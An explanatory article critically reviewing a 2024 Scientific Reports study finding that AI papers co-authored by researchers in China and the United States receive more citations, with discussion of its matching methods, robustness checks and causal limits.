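# Talal Rahwan's study of China–US collaboration and the impact of AI research

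## What is the study, and why was it done?

In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (*Scientific Reports*, November 2024), AlShebli, Memon and colleagues analyzed about 5.4 million papers and 363,000 scientists. They found that AI papers written jointly by researchers in China and the United States receive more citations in their first two years than comparable papers that either country produces without the other. For papers led from the United States, this advantage appears only in the later years of the data.

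The study uses bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, their authors and their citations. "Impact" here means only the number of citations a paper receives in the two years after publication. The team did not judge whether any given paper was correct or useful.

### The authors and the article's history

The study's four authors list affiliations with three universities, none of them in China. Bedoor AlShebli works in the Social Science Division of New York University Abu Dhabi, and Talal Rahwan works in its Science Division. Shahan Ali Memon is affiliated with both NYU Abu Dhabi and the University of Washington's Information School. James Evans is in the sociology department at the University of Chicago.

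According to the article's statement of contributions, Rahwan conceived and designed the research with AlShebli and Evans, produced the figures with AlShebli and Memon, and wrote the main text with AlShebli. AlShebli and Memon collected and processed the data.

AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023) first posted the manuscript online on 21 April 2023 as a preprint, a version shared before journal publication. *Scientific Reports* received it on 7 June 2024 and accepted it on 13 November, the day the authors uploaded a revised preprint. The journal published the article later that month.

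### The policies behind the question

AlShebli and colleagues give two reasons for studying China and the United States. The first is the scale of research and AI funding in the two countries. In 2019, the United States spent $656 billion on research and development and China spent $526 billion, together nearly half of the world's total. In 2020, start-ups in the two countries received 82% of global AI venture capital. The second reason is political tension, for which they cite a series of policies and warnings between 2017 and 2021.

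China's New Generation AI Development Plan came first, in July 2017. It aimed to make AI the driving force of the country's industrial and economic transformation by 2025, and to make China one of the world's main centres of AI innovation by 2030.

The US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018, according to *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative but Remains Focused on China-Related Enforcement*, a client note from the law firm Skadden (Kwok, 2022). The programme aimed to counter what the government saw as Chinese threats to national security, with an emphasis on intellectual property and technology. By the department's own count, about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state (Department of Justice, 2020). Prosecutors also pursued academics for research grant fraud, and these were the cases that alarmed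 universities.

The Initiative ended on 23 February 2022, when Matthew Olsen, then head of the department's National Security Division, announced the decision in a speech. In that speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he maintained that genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutions. But he conceded that grouping cases under China's name had fed a perception that the department applied a lower standard when it investigated people with ties to that country, and he passed on scientists' complaints of "a chilling atmosphere". A broader strategy that also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea replaced the Initiative. AlShebli and colleagues mention the Initiative's launch but not its end, which came more than two and a half years before their article.

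The dispute has since returned. Seth reported in *China Initiative 2.0* (June 2026) that lawyers and activists see a new and more aggressive campaign against Chinese researchers. One of the lawyers, former federal prosecutor Robert Fisher, described a "large uptick" in investigations, most of which had not yet led to charges.

The National Institutes of Health, the U.S. government's main funder of medical research, began investigating hundreds of scientists in 2018. Most cases concerned resources the scientists had received from China. A later study by Jia and colleagues found a marked fall in joint work in the life sciences. In 2020, China's Ministry of Science and Technology changed how institutions evaluate researchers. The reform, called the Evaluation of Representative Outcomes, encourages scholars to publish in domestic journals and plays down the importance of international ones. AlShebli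 and colleagues think this could hinder international collaboration, presumably because scientists with less to gain from publishing in international journals have less reason to look for foreign coauthors.

The last item on their list is the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created to advise on the technology. The commissioners warned that the United States could lose its technological dominance to China, and urged the country to mobilise its experts and allies.

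Of these measures, only the Chinese plan and the commission's report deal specifically with AI. The NIH inquiries concerned medical research. None of the measures, as the authors describe them, forbids anyone to write an AI paper with a colleague in the other country. If they reduce collaboration, it is by making it look risky or unrewarding. The policies explain why the authors asked their question, but the study cannot show how far they discouraged collaboration in AI, because its data end in 2021 and mostly cover the years before the policies could have had much effect.

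The authors put three questions:

1. How do the United States and China rank in the world in the novelty, quantity and impact of their AI research?
2. Do scientists who move from one country to the other go on working with coauthors in the country they left, and how often?
3. Do researchers in the two countries have more impact when they work together?

The article takes its title from the third question. The researchers had to answer the first question before the third, because comparing joint papers with the rest depends on knowing what each country produces by itself.

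### How the study counts papers and scientists

All the study's counts come from the Microsoft Academic Graph (MAG), a database of more than 263 million scientific publications. MAG records each publication's date, place of publication, authors, affiliations and citations. The study counts a paper as AI if MAG labels it as AI. This leaves out some work that most readers would call AI, because the researchers included papers labelled as machine learning, computer vision, pattern recognition or natural language processing only in a separate check. MAG is also biased towards the English-speaking world and lacks papers written in Chinese, so it understates China's output, as the researchers acknowledge.

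The study assigns a paper to a country by its last author's affiliation, because the last name on a scientific paper by convention usually belongs to the head of the laboratory that hosted most of the work. A paper is U.S.-led if its last author has an affiliation in the United States, and China-led if its last author has one in China. It is a joint paper if the last author is in one of the two countries and at least one coauthor is in the other. A paper by five researchers in Beijing and a last author at Stanford is therefore a U.S.-led joint paper, even if the Beijing researchers did most of the work. If the last author were in London instead, the paper would be neither U.S.-led nor China-led, and the study would not count it as a collaboration between the two countries. The rule also has no category for papers that two laboratories led together.

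To count as an AI scientist, a person must have written at least three papers, most of them on AI. This excludes beginners, and biologists or economists who have used AI once or twice. Someone with simultaneous affiliations in both China and the US counts once in each, so the national totals overlap slightly. Under these definitions, there were 5,399,828 papers and 362,929 scientists for the years 2000 to 2021.

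Most of these methods come from an earlier project by AlShebli, Rahwan and four other colleagues. *Beijing's central role in global artificial intelligence research* (AlShebli, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) used the same database, last-author rule and two-year citation count on 2.2 million papers from 1990 to 2019, but sorted them by city. Its test for an AI scientist was nearly the same, requiring at least half of a person's papers to be about AI. Beijing had been home to more AI scientists than any other city since 1995, had produced the most AI papers since 2002 and had drawn the most citations since 2007.

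The team also wanted to know which cities connect East and West, counting every city outside the United States and Europe as Eastern, even Sydney. They built networks of citations, coauthorships and moves between cities, found the shortest paths from Eastern cities to Western ones and back, and counted how many of those paths ran through each city. In the coauthorship network, Beijing's score exceeded that of all other cities combined. Much of Beijing's position was due to the number of papers it produced, since researchers in Western cities cited those papers less often than if they had picked papers at random from the world's output.

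The 2022 study mapped coauthorship between East and West, which was rarer than coauthorship within either, but did not test whether East–West papers had more impact than others. The 2024 article examines that question for China and the United States, the two countries that produce the most AI research.

### Where the two countries stood

China and the US are far ahead of every other country in the totals for 2000 to 2021, but they have different strengths. Hit papers, in the last row of the table, are the 1% of papers with the highest impact in their publication year.

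| Measure, 2000–2021 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 1,365,452 | 957,840 |
| Share of the world's AI papers | 25.2% | 17.7% |
| AI scientists | 94,363 | 105,103 |
| Citations within two years | 7,368,464 | 2,157,122 |
| Share of the world's hit papers | 43.9% | 10.9% |

China had more scientists, while the United States had more papers and far more citations. U.S.-led papers averaged about 5.4 citations each, and China-led papers about 2.3. The U.S. share of hit papers was 1.7 times its share of all papers, while China's was about 0.6 times. For a country whose papers had average impact, that ratio would be about 1.

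The two-decade totals obscure changes over time. China's yearly output caught up with that of the United States by 2010 and then fell slightly behind again. Its lead in the number of scientists came from rapid growth in the last five years of the data. Average impact rose in both countries, and China's share of hit papers grew while the American share fell a little.

Highly cited work isn't necessarily new, so AlShebli and colleagues added two measures of novelty. Context novelty, which Uzzi and colleagues devised in 2013, is based on how often AI papers cite each pair of journals in a paper's reference list together, compared with what chance would predict. Unusually rare pairs make a paper novel. Content novelty, from earlier work by Shi and Evans, applies a similar idea to keywords. A statistical model estimates how likely a set of keywords is to appear in one paper, given how close the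 topics usually are and how popular each one is, and an unlikely combination counts as novel.

The average China-led paper matched or exceeded the average U.S.-led one in context novelty for most of the two decades, and China caught up in its share of the most novel 1% in recent years. China remained behind in content novelty. The broad trends held when the researchers repeated the context novelty calculation without venues that first appeared after 2015. They did this to check whether the many new journals and conferences had inflated the result, since pairs that include a new venue are bound to be rare.

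These figures stop before the rise of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, and the balance of output has since changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts China's share of the world's AI publications in 2024 at 17.8% and that of the United States at 7.3%. China's share is not comparable with the 17.7% in the table, because the index uses a different database, credits a paper to every country among its authors' affiliations, and could not assign a country to 39.3% of publications. Excluding those publications raises the shares to roughly 29% for China and 12% for the United States.

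## Are joint papers cited more, and how was that measured?

National totals combine the papers a country's laboratories write with and without foreign colleagues. To separate them, AlShebli and colleagues sorted papers into four groups by whether the U.S. or China led the paper and whether it had a coauthor in the other country. The counts below are for 2018 and come from the 2023 preprint.

| Group | Last author in | Coauthors | Papers in 2018 |
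|---|---|---|---|
| U.S.-led, with China | United States | At least one in China | 4,716 |
| U.S.-led, without China | United States | None in China | 76,392 |
| China-led, with the US | China | At least one in the United States | 3,699 |
| China-led, without the US | China | None in the United States | 53,645 |

The two "without" groups include both domestic papers and papers written with other foreign partners. If a Stanford laboratory writes a paper with someone in Toronto, that paper counts as U.S.-led without China. The study therefore compares a laboratory's papers written with collaborators in one particular country against all its other papers.

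### How rare are joint papers?

Researchers in the two countries wrote fewer than 1,000 joint AI papers a year before 2010 and more than 8,400 in 2018. Joint papers were still only 5.8% of U.S.-led AI papers and 6.5% of China-led ones in 2018.

The figure of about 6% depends on the last-author rule. A joint paper whose last author is in Beijing isn't counted as American, even though it has an American coauthor. If a paper counted toward every country where it has an author, the 8,415 joint papers would make up roughly 10% of American output and 14% of Chinese output, excluding papers whose last author is in a third country.

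The share of joint papers also depends on the database. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* uses the Web of Science, an index of scholarly publications, and finds that papers with coauthors in China made up 14% of all U.S. AI papers from 1991 to 2019. Web of Science counts in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) imply a share of nearly 30% for 2017 to 2021. But in the computer science database that the paper uses for most of its analysis, joint papers are less than 12% of the AI papers with an author in China. Joint work is rare in AlShebli and colleagues' data, but their 6% figure can't be taken as the share of AI research that the two countries do together.

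### Why raw averages mislead

Simply comparing the average citations of each group would overstate the advantage of joint papers, because they differ from the rest in ways that affect citations regardless of who the coauthors are.

Joint papers differ from other papers in age and team size. They are concentrated in the later years of the data, when the average AI paper in both countries was receiving more citations than before. They also have more authors on average, and papers with more authors tend to attract more citations, partly because each author may cite the work in later papers and has colleagues who may notice it.

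The third factor is the standing of the last author's institution. When a China-led paper has an American coauthor, its last author is more likely to work at one of the 100 institutions with the highest impact in AI. A raw comparison of citations would therefore partly reflect the gap between China's leading universities and its ordinary ones. AlShebli and colleagues report this pattern only for China-led papers, but they control for affiliation in both countries.

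### How the matching works

To remove these differences, the team used coarsened exact matching, a method that compares two groups only within cells whose members share the same values, or ranges of values, on chosen characteristics. They cite Iacus, King and Porro (2012), *Causal Inference Without Balance Checking*, for the method, though the idea is much older. King, in *Matching without Balance Checking*, a set of slides, calls it "simple (and ancient)" and breaks it into steps:

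1. Choose the characteristics to hold constant, and group their values into ranges where exact values would be too fine. Years of schooling, for instance, might become grade school, high school, college and graduate school.
2. Sort every case into a cell with the others that share its values on all the characteristics.
3. Discard any cell that contains only one of the two groups, since it offers nothing to compare.
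4. Compare the outcomes of the remaining cases, weighting them for the size of their cells.

For this comparison, the study matched papers on publication year, team size and the last author's affiliation. For example, it would compare a U.S.-led 2018 paper that had five authors, one of them in Shanghai, to other five-author papers from 2018 that had a last author at the same university and no coauthor in China. The researchers seem to have matched on exact team size, because they mention grouping teams of five or more only in a later check on a smaller sample.

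The weights in the last step can change the result considerably. For example, a university might have two cells. The first holds one joint paper and nine others that average 6 citations. The second, with larger teams, holds three joint papers and two others that average 14. A plain average of the eleven other papers is about 7.5. But three of the four joint papers are in the second cell, so the fair benchmark gives that cell three quarters of the weight and comes to 12. Using the plain average instead would greatly overstate how well the joint papers did.

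Matching excludes joint papers that have no counterpart, so the result describes only those that have one. Papers by very large teams, or from universities that publish little on AI, are presumably less likely to have a match. Matching also balances only the factors the researchers included, which leaves out a paper's subject and its authors' talent. Both matter in judging whether collaboration causes the difference.

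### The citation premium in 2018

The matched papers provide a benchmark for the joint ones. The citation premium is the percentage by which the joint papers' average impact exceeds that benchmark:

premium = 100 × (joint mean − matched mean) / matched mean

For 2018, the latest year in the preprint's tables, AlShebli and colleagues report an average of 16.27 citations for U.S.-led joint papers and 10.36 for the matched papers without China, so the joint papers averaged 5.91 more citations, or 57% more. China-led joint papers averaged 11.37 citations and their matches 7.86, a difference of 3.51, or 45% more for the joint papers.

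Both benchmarks are well above the two countries' averages for 2000 to 2021, about 5.4 and 2.3 citations. Some of the gap reflects the general rise in citations over those two decades. The rest probably reflects the matching, which gives more weight to large teams and to institutions where joint papers are common. If so, comparing joint papers with all the papers each country wrote without the other would have produced a much larger, misleading premium.

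### How the premium changed over time

The preprint's yearly tables run from 2005 to 2018, and the two countries have quite different histories in them.

| Publication years | China-led joint papers | U.S.-led joint papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2012 | Significant premium every year | No significant premium; estimates negative |
| 2013–2014 | Significant premium both years | No significant premium |
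| 2015–2018 | Significant premium every year | Significant premium every year |
| 2018 alone | +45% | +57% |

"Significant" here refers to the team's t-tests. A t-test estimates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference between two averages at least as large as the one observed. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 5%.

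Throughout the study period, papers from Chinese laboratories were cited more when they had an American coauthor. Papers from American laboratories were not cited more with a Chinese coauthor until 2015, but by 2018 the difference was larger for them than for Chinese laboratories' papers.

In the abstract of the published article, AlShebli and colleagues write that the two countries have "always been more impactful when collaborating". This is too strong for U.S.-led papers, and it conflicts with their results section, where they acknowledge that there was no difference for those papers in the first decade of the analysis.

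The preprint's two statistical methods give different results for U.S.-led papers, which is another reason for caution. Alongside the t-tests, the team calculated bootstrap intervals by drawing many random samples from the same papers and seeing how much the result varied. For U.S.-led papers, these intervals exclude zero in 2005 to 2010, in 2012 and in 2014, although the p-values for all those years are above 5%. The estimates up to 2012 were negative, so the intervals suggest that U.S.-led joint papers received *fewer* citations than their matches in most of those early years. The t-tests show no clear difference, so neither method supports the claim that joint papers are "always" cited more.

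It is hard to know which to prefer. Citations are very unevenly distributed, so a few famous papers can change an average greatly, especially in the early years, when there were few joint papers. The article's text follows the t-tests, which give the more cautious answer.

The published article and the preprint also differ slightly on when the premium for U.S.-led papers began. The article places it in the "last five years" of the analysis, and the preprint in the last four. The published analysis may run a year longer, or the team may have decided to include 2014. Either way, the premium is recent and based on only a few years of data.

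### Do joint papers beat purely American ones?

The study compares papers only within one lead country, so its averages do not show whether Chinese laboratories with American help now outdo American laboratories without Chinese help. The 2018 averages were 11.37 citations for China-led joint papers and 10.36 for the matched U.S.-led papers without China. But the team chose those American papers to resemble U.S.-led joint papers in team size and affiliation, and did not match them to China-led papers.

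That design is sensible for the team's question, because researchers in Boston deciding whether to work with colleagues in Beijing want to know how their own papers would otherwise fare. But the article's title is easy to misread as a claim that joint papers are better than anything either country writes alone, which the study did not test.

Min and colleagues come closer, although their main subject is whether China imitated American AI research as it caught up. They match joint AI papers both to papers whose authors are all in China and to papers whose authors are all in the United States. Matched papers must share the same year, journal or conference, and number of authors. If a joint paper has several matches, they share its weight equally. This left 3,229 joint AI papers from 2000 to 2019, a small sample compared with the 8,415 that AlShebli and colleagues count in 2018 alone. Citations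 differed significantly among the three sets, and Min and colleagues conclude that joint work is more highly cited than either country's separate work.

They present the matched averages only in charts, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Their unmatched Web of Science figures for 2017 to 2021 give a rough idea. In the first row of the table, 1 is the world average for the field.

| Measure | Joint | U.S. without China | China without the US |
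|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized citation impact | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Papers with at least one citation | 83.5% | 73.6% | 72.7% |
| Papers among the top 10% by citations | 28.5% | 23.7% | 17% |
| Papers among the top 1% by citations | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.3% |

Joint papers rank first on every measure. Their average impact is almost 70% higher than that of Chinese papers without the United States, but only 8% higher than that of American papers without China. The papers were not matched on traits such as team size, so larger teams could account for a lead as small as 8%.

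Min and colleagues matched papers by journal or conference, which helps account for the citations a paper is likely to collect just for appearing in a prominent venue. Matching this way may be too strict. If a foreign coauthor helps a team get into a better conference, comparing papers within the same conference hides part of the benefit. AlShebli and colleagues did not match on venue, so their citation premium includes any such help. Neither choice is simply correct, but it is somewhat reassuring that both studies found joint papers were cited more.

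### Do other measures agree?

AlShebli and colleagues repeated their analysis in several ways to check whether the result depended on how they defined impact, AI or collaboration. For most of these checks, the article's text gives the direction of the result but not its size.

They looked first at hit papers, the top 1% of each year. Each country produced hits at a notably higher rate when it worked with the other. This is consistent with the citation premium, but doesn't show whether the typical joint paper does better. An average can rise because most papers gain a little or because a few gain enormously, and the second would also raise the hit rate. Min and colleagues' finding that fewer joint papers go uncited is more helpful because it concerns the bottom of the distribution, though that comparison is also unmatched.

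The team next extended the citation window from two years to five. China-led papers again did better with American coauthors, and U.S.-led papers did better with Chinese coauthors in recent years. Two-year and five-year counts had a correlation of 0.85, partly because the five-year count includes the first two years. The longer window also leaves fewer years in which to see the benefit to U.S.-led papers, which began around 2015. The data end in 2021, so only papers from 2016 or earlier had five full years to collect citations.

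A third check widened the definition of AI to include subfields that the main analysis leaves out, such as computer vision and machine learning. The main finding held both when the team analysed these subfields separately and when it combined them with the original papers. Unfortunately, natural language processing, the subfield that produced large language models, had too few joint papers to study by itself, so the team merged it with machine learning.

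Under the main rule, a paper counts as joint if it has just one coauthor in the other country, even one who is fifth of eight authors and contributed little. The team therefore repeated the analysis with only those papers whose *first* author was in the other country. In many sciences the first author has done most of the work, so these papers involve a substantial contribution from both sides. The team found the same broad trends, so token coauthors are unlikely to explain the premium.

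Which country appears to lead joint research also depends on whether first or last authors are counted. In the 2018 counts, the last author was in the United States on 56% of the joint papers. But Min and colleagues found that the first author was in China on more than half of the joint papers from 2000 onwards, and on over 75% in the years after 2018. The databases differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a researcher in China often does most of the work with a senior colleague in the United States.

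The last check replaced citations with publication in leading conferences, which in AI often carry as much prestige as journals. AlShebli and colleagues took the ten most prominent AI venues according to Google's rankings and kept the five that also hold the top grade from CORE, a ranking that gives this grade to only 7% of computer science conferences:

- AAAI, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence
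- ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations
- ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning
- IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence
- NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems

The team calculated the percentage of papers in each of the four groups that appeared at these conferences. Joint papers had the higher percentage whichever country led them. This was true at each of the five conferences, and the difference was largest in recent years.

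This measure is useful because reviewers there do not see the authors' names or affiliations, so a famous university should not sway them directly. In practice, many AI papers are already online as preprints when the reviewers read them, and some reviewers will recognise the work. But the measure still adds to the citation counts, because it reflects the judgment of other specialists before any citations exist.

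This is weaker evidence than the matched premium, however, because the team reports these rates for each whole group, without matching. The larger teams behind joint papers, and the stronger institutions behind the China-led ones, may account for some or all of the difference. The rates are also the share of a group's papers that appeared at the five conferences, not the share of its submissions that were accepted. A group that submits more of its work to those conferences will therefore have a higher rate even if reviewers treat every paper alike.

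## Does working together cause the higher impact?

AlShebli and colleagues suggest that science could benefit if governments promoted collaboration between China and the United States instead of suppressing it. That follows only if collaboration itself raises a paper's impact. If joint papers do well because unusually talented people write them, those people might do just as well with colleagues at home, and persuading other researchers to form such collaborations would achieve little.

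The study matches papers on year, team size and the last author's affiliation. This supports a causal reading only if no other trait affects both whether a paper is joint and how many citations it receives. If short titles attract citations, for example, the comparison is still fair as long as joint teams use them no more than other teams do. But if joint teams tend to choose fashionable topics, and those topics attract citations, then some of the premium is due to the topic.

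### Do better scientists collaborate?

Two professors at the same university can differ greatly in ability and reputation, and the better-known one will find it easier to recruit partners abroad. Matching on affiliation doesn't control for these differences.

Scientists who had moved between the two countries, an unusually accomplished group, may account for many of the joint papers. In the study's data, they had more experience, citations and papers than scientists in their new country who had not moved. AI scientists in the United States who had come from China worked with coauthors in China on 42% of their papers, compared with 1.5% for similar scientists who had not moved. Scientists in China who had come from the United States worked with coauthors there on 54% of their papers, compared with 2.8% for similar scientists who had not moved.

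The team compared papers that had the same last author. For example, they would compare a Stanford professor's papers with a coauthor in Shanghai to the same professor's papers without one, which keeps the professor's talent and reputation roughly constant. Joint papers still received more citations, especially in recent years. This is the best causal evidence in the study, and it makes it hard to attribute all of the extra citations to better laboratory heads.

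However, few scientists have suitable papers of both kinds, so the team loosened the matching. Papers could be up to two years apart, and all teams of five or more counted as the same size. Both changes probably favour joint papers. Joint work was increasing, so the joint paper in a comparison will more often be the newer one, and average citations were also rising. Joint teams also tend to be larger, probably even among teams of five or more. The article's text does not give the size of the premium in this check, so it is hard to judge how much these differences matter.

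The same last author can also lead very different teams. A professor may bring in a foreign partner only for the best-funded project, or may find a coauthor in Beijing who would improve any laboratory's work. In the second case, collaboration does help, but because of the coauthor's ability rather than their location. Differences in topic are less of a concern because the premium also appeared when the team analyzed computer vision and other subfields separately. But some topics within computer vision are much more popular than others, so topic could still explain part of the premium.

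### Do only promising projects survive?

In their 2023 preprint, AlShebli and colleagues considered whether the inconvenience of the time difference might by itself explain the higher impact of China–US papers. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of New York. Researchers will put up with late-night calls for a promising idea but may abandon a mediocre one. Abandoned projects produce no papers, so the published joint papers would be better than average even if collaboration had improved none of them.

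The team tested whether distance weeds out weak projects by looking at South Korea and Canada, whose time difference is similar to that between China and the US. If the explanation were right, joint papers between South Korea and Canada should also have a citation premium. Using papers from 2015 to 2018 and the same matching method, the team found none. When one country led, joint papers averaged 6.40 citations and their matches 7.09 (p = 0.86). When the other led, the averages were 6.03 and 5.72 (p = 0.93). The team concluded that the result contradicted the explanation and that other factors were behind the China–US premium.

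This conclusion is too strong, because the test had only 169 joint papers in one direction and 103 in the other. If the p-values come from ordinary two-sided t-tests, a difference of 0.69 citations with a p-value of 0.86 implies a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in an estimate) of about 3.9 citations. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 8 fewer citations for joint papers to 7 more, and 7 more would be a premium of almost 100%. The same calculation in the other direction allows a premium of up to about 125%. The China–US premiums in 2018 were much smaller than either figure, so the test could have missed premiums as large as the China–US ones for South Korea and Canada.

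Time zones are only one obstacle to working across borders. Language, visas and political suspicion may discourage weak projects between China and the United States more than those between South Korea and Canada.

The published article's main text mentions neither the explanation nor the test. AlShebli and colleagues list only three tables in the 2024 revision, all used in the article for other results, so they seem to have removed the comparison from the supplement as well. That leaves the explanation without a direct test, though the article has some indirect evidence against it. The team found premiums for the United States with Canada and for China with South Korea, where time zones are little obstacle. But even nearby partners have to coordinate two institutions, and a weak project may not seem worth that trouble.

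### Home citations

The published article also addresses the concern that scientists might cite their compatriots to raise their country's standing. The team recalculated the premium without home citations, which are those from papers produced in the same country. U.S.-led papers kept only citations from non-U.S. papers, and China-led papers only those from non-Chinese ones. The team defined a foreign paper first by its last author's affiliation and then, more strictly, as one with no author affiliated in the country in question. The same broad trends appeared each time. AlShebli and colleagues conclude that home citations cannot entirely explain the premium. That caution is appropriate, because the text does not give the size of the premium that remained.

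Home citations are certainly common in Chinese science. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, examined 202 million citations to articles that 461 leading journals published between 2000 and 2021. China received 57.2% of its citations from home and the United States 37.1%. Large countries naturally cite themselves more, because they produce more of the papers that could do the citing, so the authors subtracted each country's share of the world's publications:

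home bias = share of citations from home − share of world publications

This gives a home bias of 42.3 percentage points for China and 15.9 for the United States. China's was the largest of any country overall and in 18 of 20 fields, including computer science. The authors also found that in countries with a strong home bias, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic. They suggest some of these citations may be strategic or ceremonial, for example to please a referee.

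But home bias would explain the premium for joint papers only if they attracted more home citations than the rest. The study compares China-led papers with each other, and home bias adds citations to them whether or not they have an American coauthor. Among these papers, the joint ones seem at least as likely to attract fewer home citations, since an all-Chinese team has more colleagues in China to cite its work in return. In that case, home citations would make the premium look smaller than it is.

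### Does a joint paper simply have two audiences?

A paper with authors in both countries may be cited more simply because it reaches more readers. Each author can present it at local seminars, recommend it to colleagues and cite it in later work. A U.S.-led paper with a coauthor in Shanghai could be no better than the U.S. laboratory's other papers and still get more citations, because more people in China know about it.

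The home-citation test does not rule out the possibility that joint papers are cited more because they attract citations from both countries. For U.S.-led papers, it removes American citations but keeps Chinese ones, which a Chinese coauthor would be expected to attract. For China-led papers, it does the reverse. A proper test would remove citations from both countries and check whether joint papers were still cited more in other countries, such as Germany and Japan. The article reports no such test.

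Chemistry offers good evidence that the two audiences are partly separate. In *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022) studied 751 of the most prolific chemists outside the United States, 156 of them in China. They matched 6,905 papers from the Chinese laboratories to 9,287 papers from other countries on journal, year, team size, the laboratory head's career stage and citations from outside the United States. American papers on closely related topics were 28% less likely to cite the Chinese papers than the matched papers from other countries.

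Ethnic prejudice is an unlikely explanation, because researchers with Chinese names who worked outside China did not face the same discount. Contacts seem to matter more, since the discount was only half as large for Chinese researchers who had done some of their training in the United States. An American coauthor might similarly help a China-led AI paper by bringing it to the attention of people who would otherwise overlook it.

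The chemistry results are less helpful for U.S.-led papers. Qiu and colleagues found that researchers in China cite American work at least as readily as work from other foreign countries, so American laboratories aren't under-cited in the same way. But they cite Chinese work most readily, and a Chinese coauthor may give an American paper some of that advantage.

The same separation exists in AI. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) counted how often each pair of countries wrote papers together and cited each other in almost two million AI papers. It compared these counts with random networks in which each country kept, on average, its total number of links and partners. China and the United States collaborated with and cited each other less than the random networks predicted, and this shortfall became more statistically significant between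 2000 and 2021, even though the raw counts rose.

The timing also fits. The premium for U.S.-led papers appeared around 2015, and China's AI workforce grew especially fast in the last five years of the data, so a Chinese coauthor would have given access to a much larger readership in 2018 than in 2008.

If extra readers explain the premium, collaboration would still be its cause. Research is more useful when more people know about it, and overcoming the neglect of good Chinese papers would be a benefit. But "more impactful" in the article's title would then mean more widely noticed, not better. Joint papers also appear at leading conferences at a higher rate, which suggests they may be better too, but that comparison was unmatched, so it isn't conclusive.

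### Is the premium special to AI?

AlShebli and colleagues checked whether joint papers have the same advantage throughout computer science by repeating the matching in seven other fields: algorithms, computer networks, computer security, databases, operating systems, programming languages and the World Wide Web. The advantage was larger in AI than in any of these fields, and they infer that collaboration between the two countries matters more in AI.

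The premium is larger in AI than in other computing fields, so a cause that works equally in all of them, such as the general prestige of an international team, can't explain all of it. Such a cause could still explain part of the AI premium. The article's text doesn't report the premiums in the other fields or any test of whether the difference could be due to chance.

The result also doesn't rule out other causes that are stronger in AI. AI was growing quickly, and a few very popular topics could attract many citations within two years. If the best-connected scientists moved into those topics first, the selection of talented people would produce a larger premium in AI than in databases or operating systems, just as a larger effect of collaboration would.

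### Problems in the statistics

Even the matching on the three chosen traits may be incomplete. Researchers who use this method often report an imbalance score, which measures how differently the two groups are spread across the matching cells. For the standard version, they add up the absolute differences between the two groups' shares in each cell and halve the total. A score of 0 means the groups have the same distribution, and 1 means they do not overlap at all.

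In the earlier example of a university with two cells, the first cell held one of the four joint papers (25%) and nine of the eleven others (82%). The second held the remaining 75% and 18%. The score is therefore about 0.57 before weighting and 0 after.

In the yearly tables of their preprint, AlShebli and colleagues report scores of 0.34 to 0.48 after matching. If they had matched exactly on year, team size and affiliation and then weighted the papers, the standard score on those traits should be 0. They don't mention weights in the tables or the article's text. The explanation may be innocent. For instance, the software may have calculated the scores without weights while the team used weights for the average citations.

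If the averages are also unweighted, the premium is probably too high, because the benchmark would give too much influence to small teams and, in China, to weaker institutions. The 2018 benchmarks were well above the national averages, but that doesn't prove the team used weights, since discarding the cells without joint papers would also raise the benchmarks. According to the article, the code is available, so other researchers could check whether the team used weights.

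The preprint's bootstrap intervals and t-tests also conflict, which is another warning sign. Some disagreement is normal when a result is close to the significance threshold, but for U.S.-led papers the two methods disagree in eight of the ten years before the premium appeared. The two calculations may have treated the matched papers differently.

If the intervals are right, the difference for U.S.-led papers went from negative to positive, so collaboration can't have had one fixed effect throughout. Even if the t-tests are right and there was no early difference, something must have changed by 2015, such as the quality of Chinese partners, the topics they worked on or the number of people in China reading the results.

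### Limits of the data

The database lacks Chinese-language papers, which could bias the premium in either direction. Citations from those papers are missing, and all-Chinese teams probably lose more of them than teams with an American member do, which would make the premium for China-led papers too large. But Chinese teams' own papers in Chinese are also missing. If these would have received few citations, including them would lower the benchmark and raise the premium. AlShebli and colleagues recommend that future studies use Chinese citation databases.

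Author order is an imperfect guide to who led the work. Theoretical computer scientists, for example, often list authors alphabetically. The last author on such a paper may have had no special role, so the study can assign the paper to the wrong country, and the same-author comparison can hold the wrong person constant. The check that required the first author to be in the other country does not solve this, because it also relies on author order.

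Citations are also only a rough measure of quality. Scientists cite papers they have built on, but they also cite papers out of courtesy or to criticise them. Even the five-year window misses "sleeping beauties", papers that others begin to cite only after many years, sometimes a decade.

### What other studies of collaboration found

Earlier findings are mixed on whether international work has more impact. AlShebli and colleagues cite studies that found a benefit for scientists in Britain and Norway. They also cite Persson (2010), who found that most highly cited U.S. papers came from domestic collaborations, and Kwiek (2021), who found that domestic collaborations had more impact than international ones for both the United States and China. One plausible reason is country size, since a Norwegian specialist may have to look abroad for the best partner, while an American can often find one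 at home.

Persson's finding conflicts with the AI results less than it seems. Most U.S. papers have no foreign coauthor, so most highly cited ones will be domestic even if international papers do better on average. Joint papers are so rare in the AI data that they would make up less than a tenth of the hits even if they were one and a half times as likely as other U.S.-led papers to become hits. Kwiek's result is harder to reconcile with the AI results, but it covers international work with every partner in six broad areas, from engineering to the humanities. Collaboration in AI with one strong partner could well be different.

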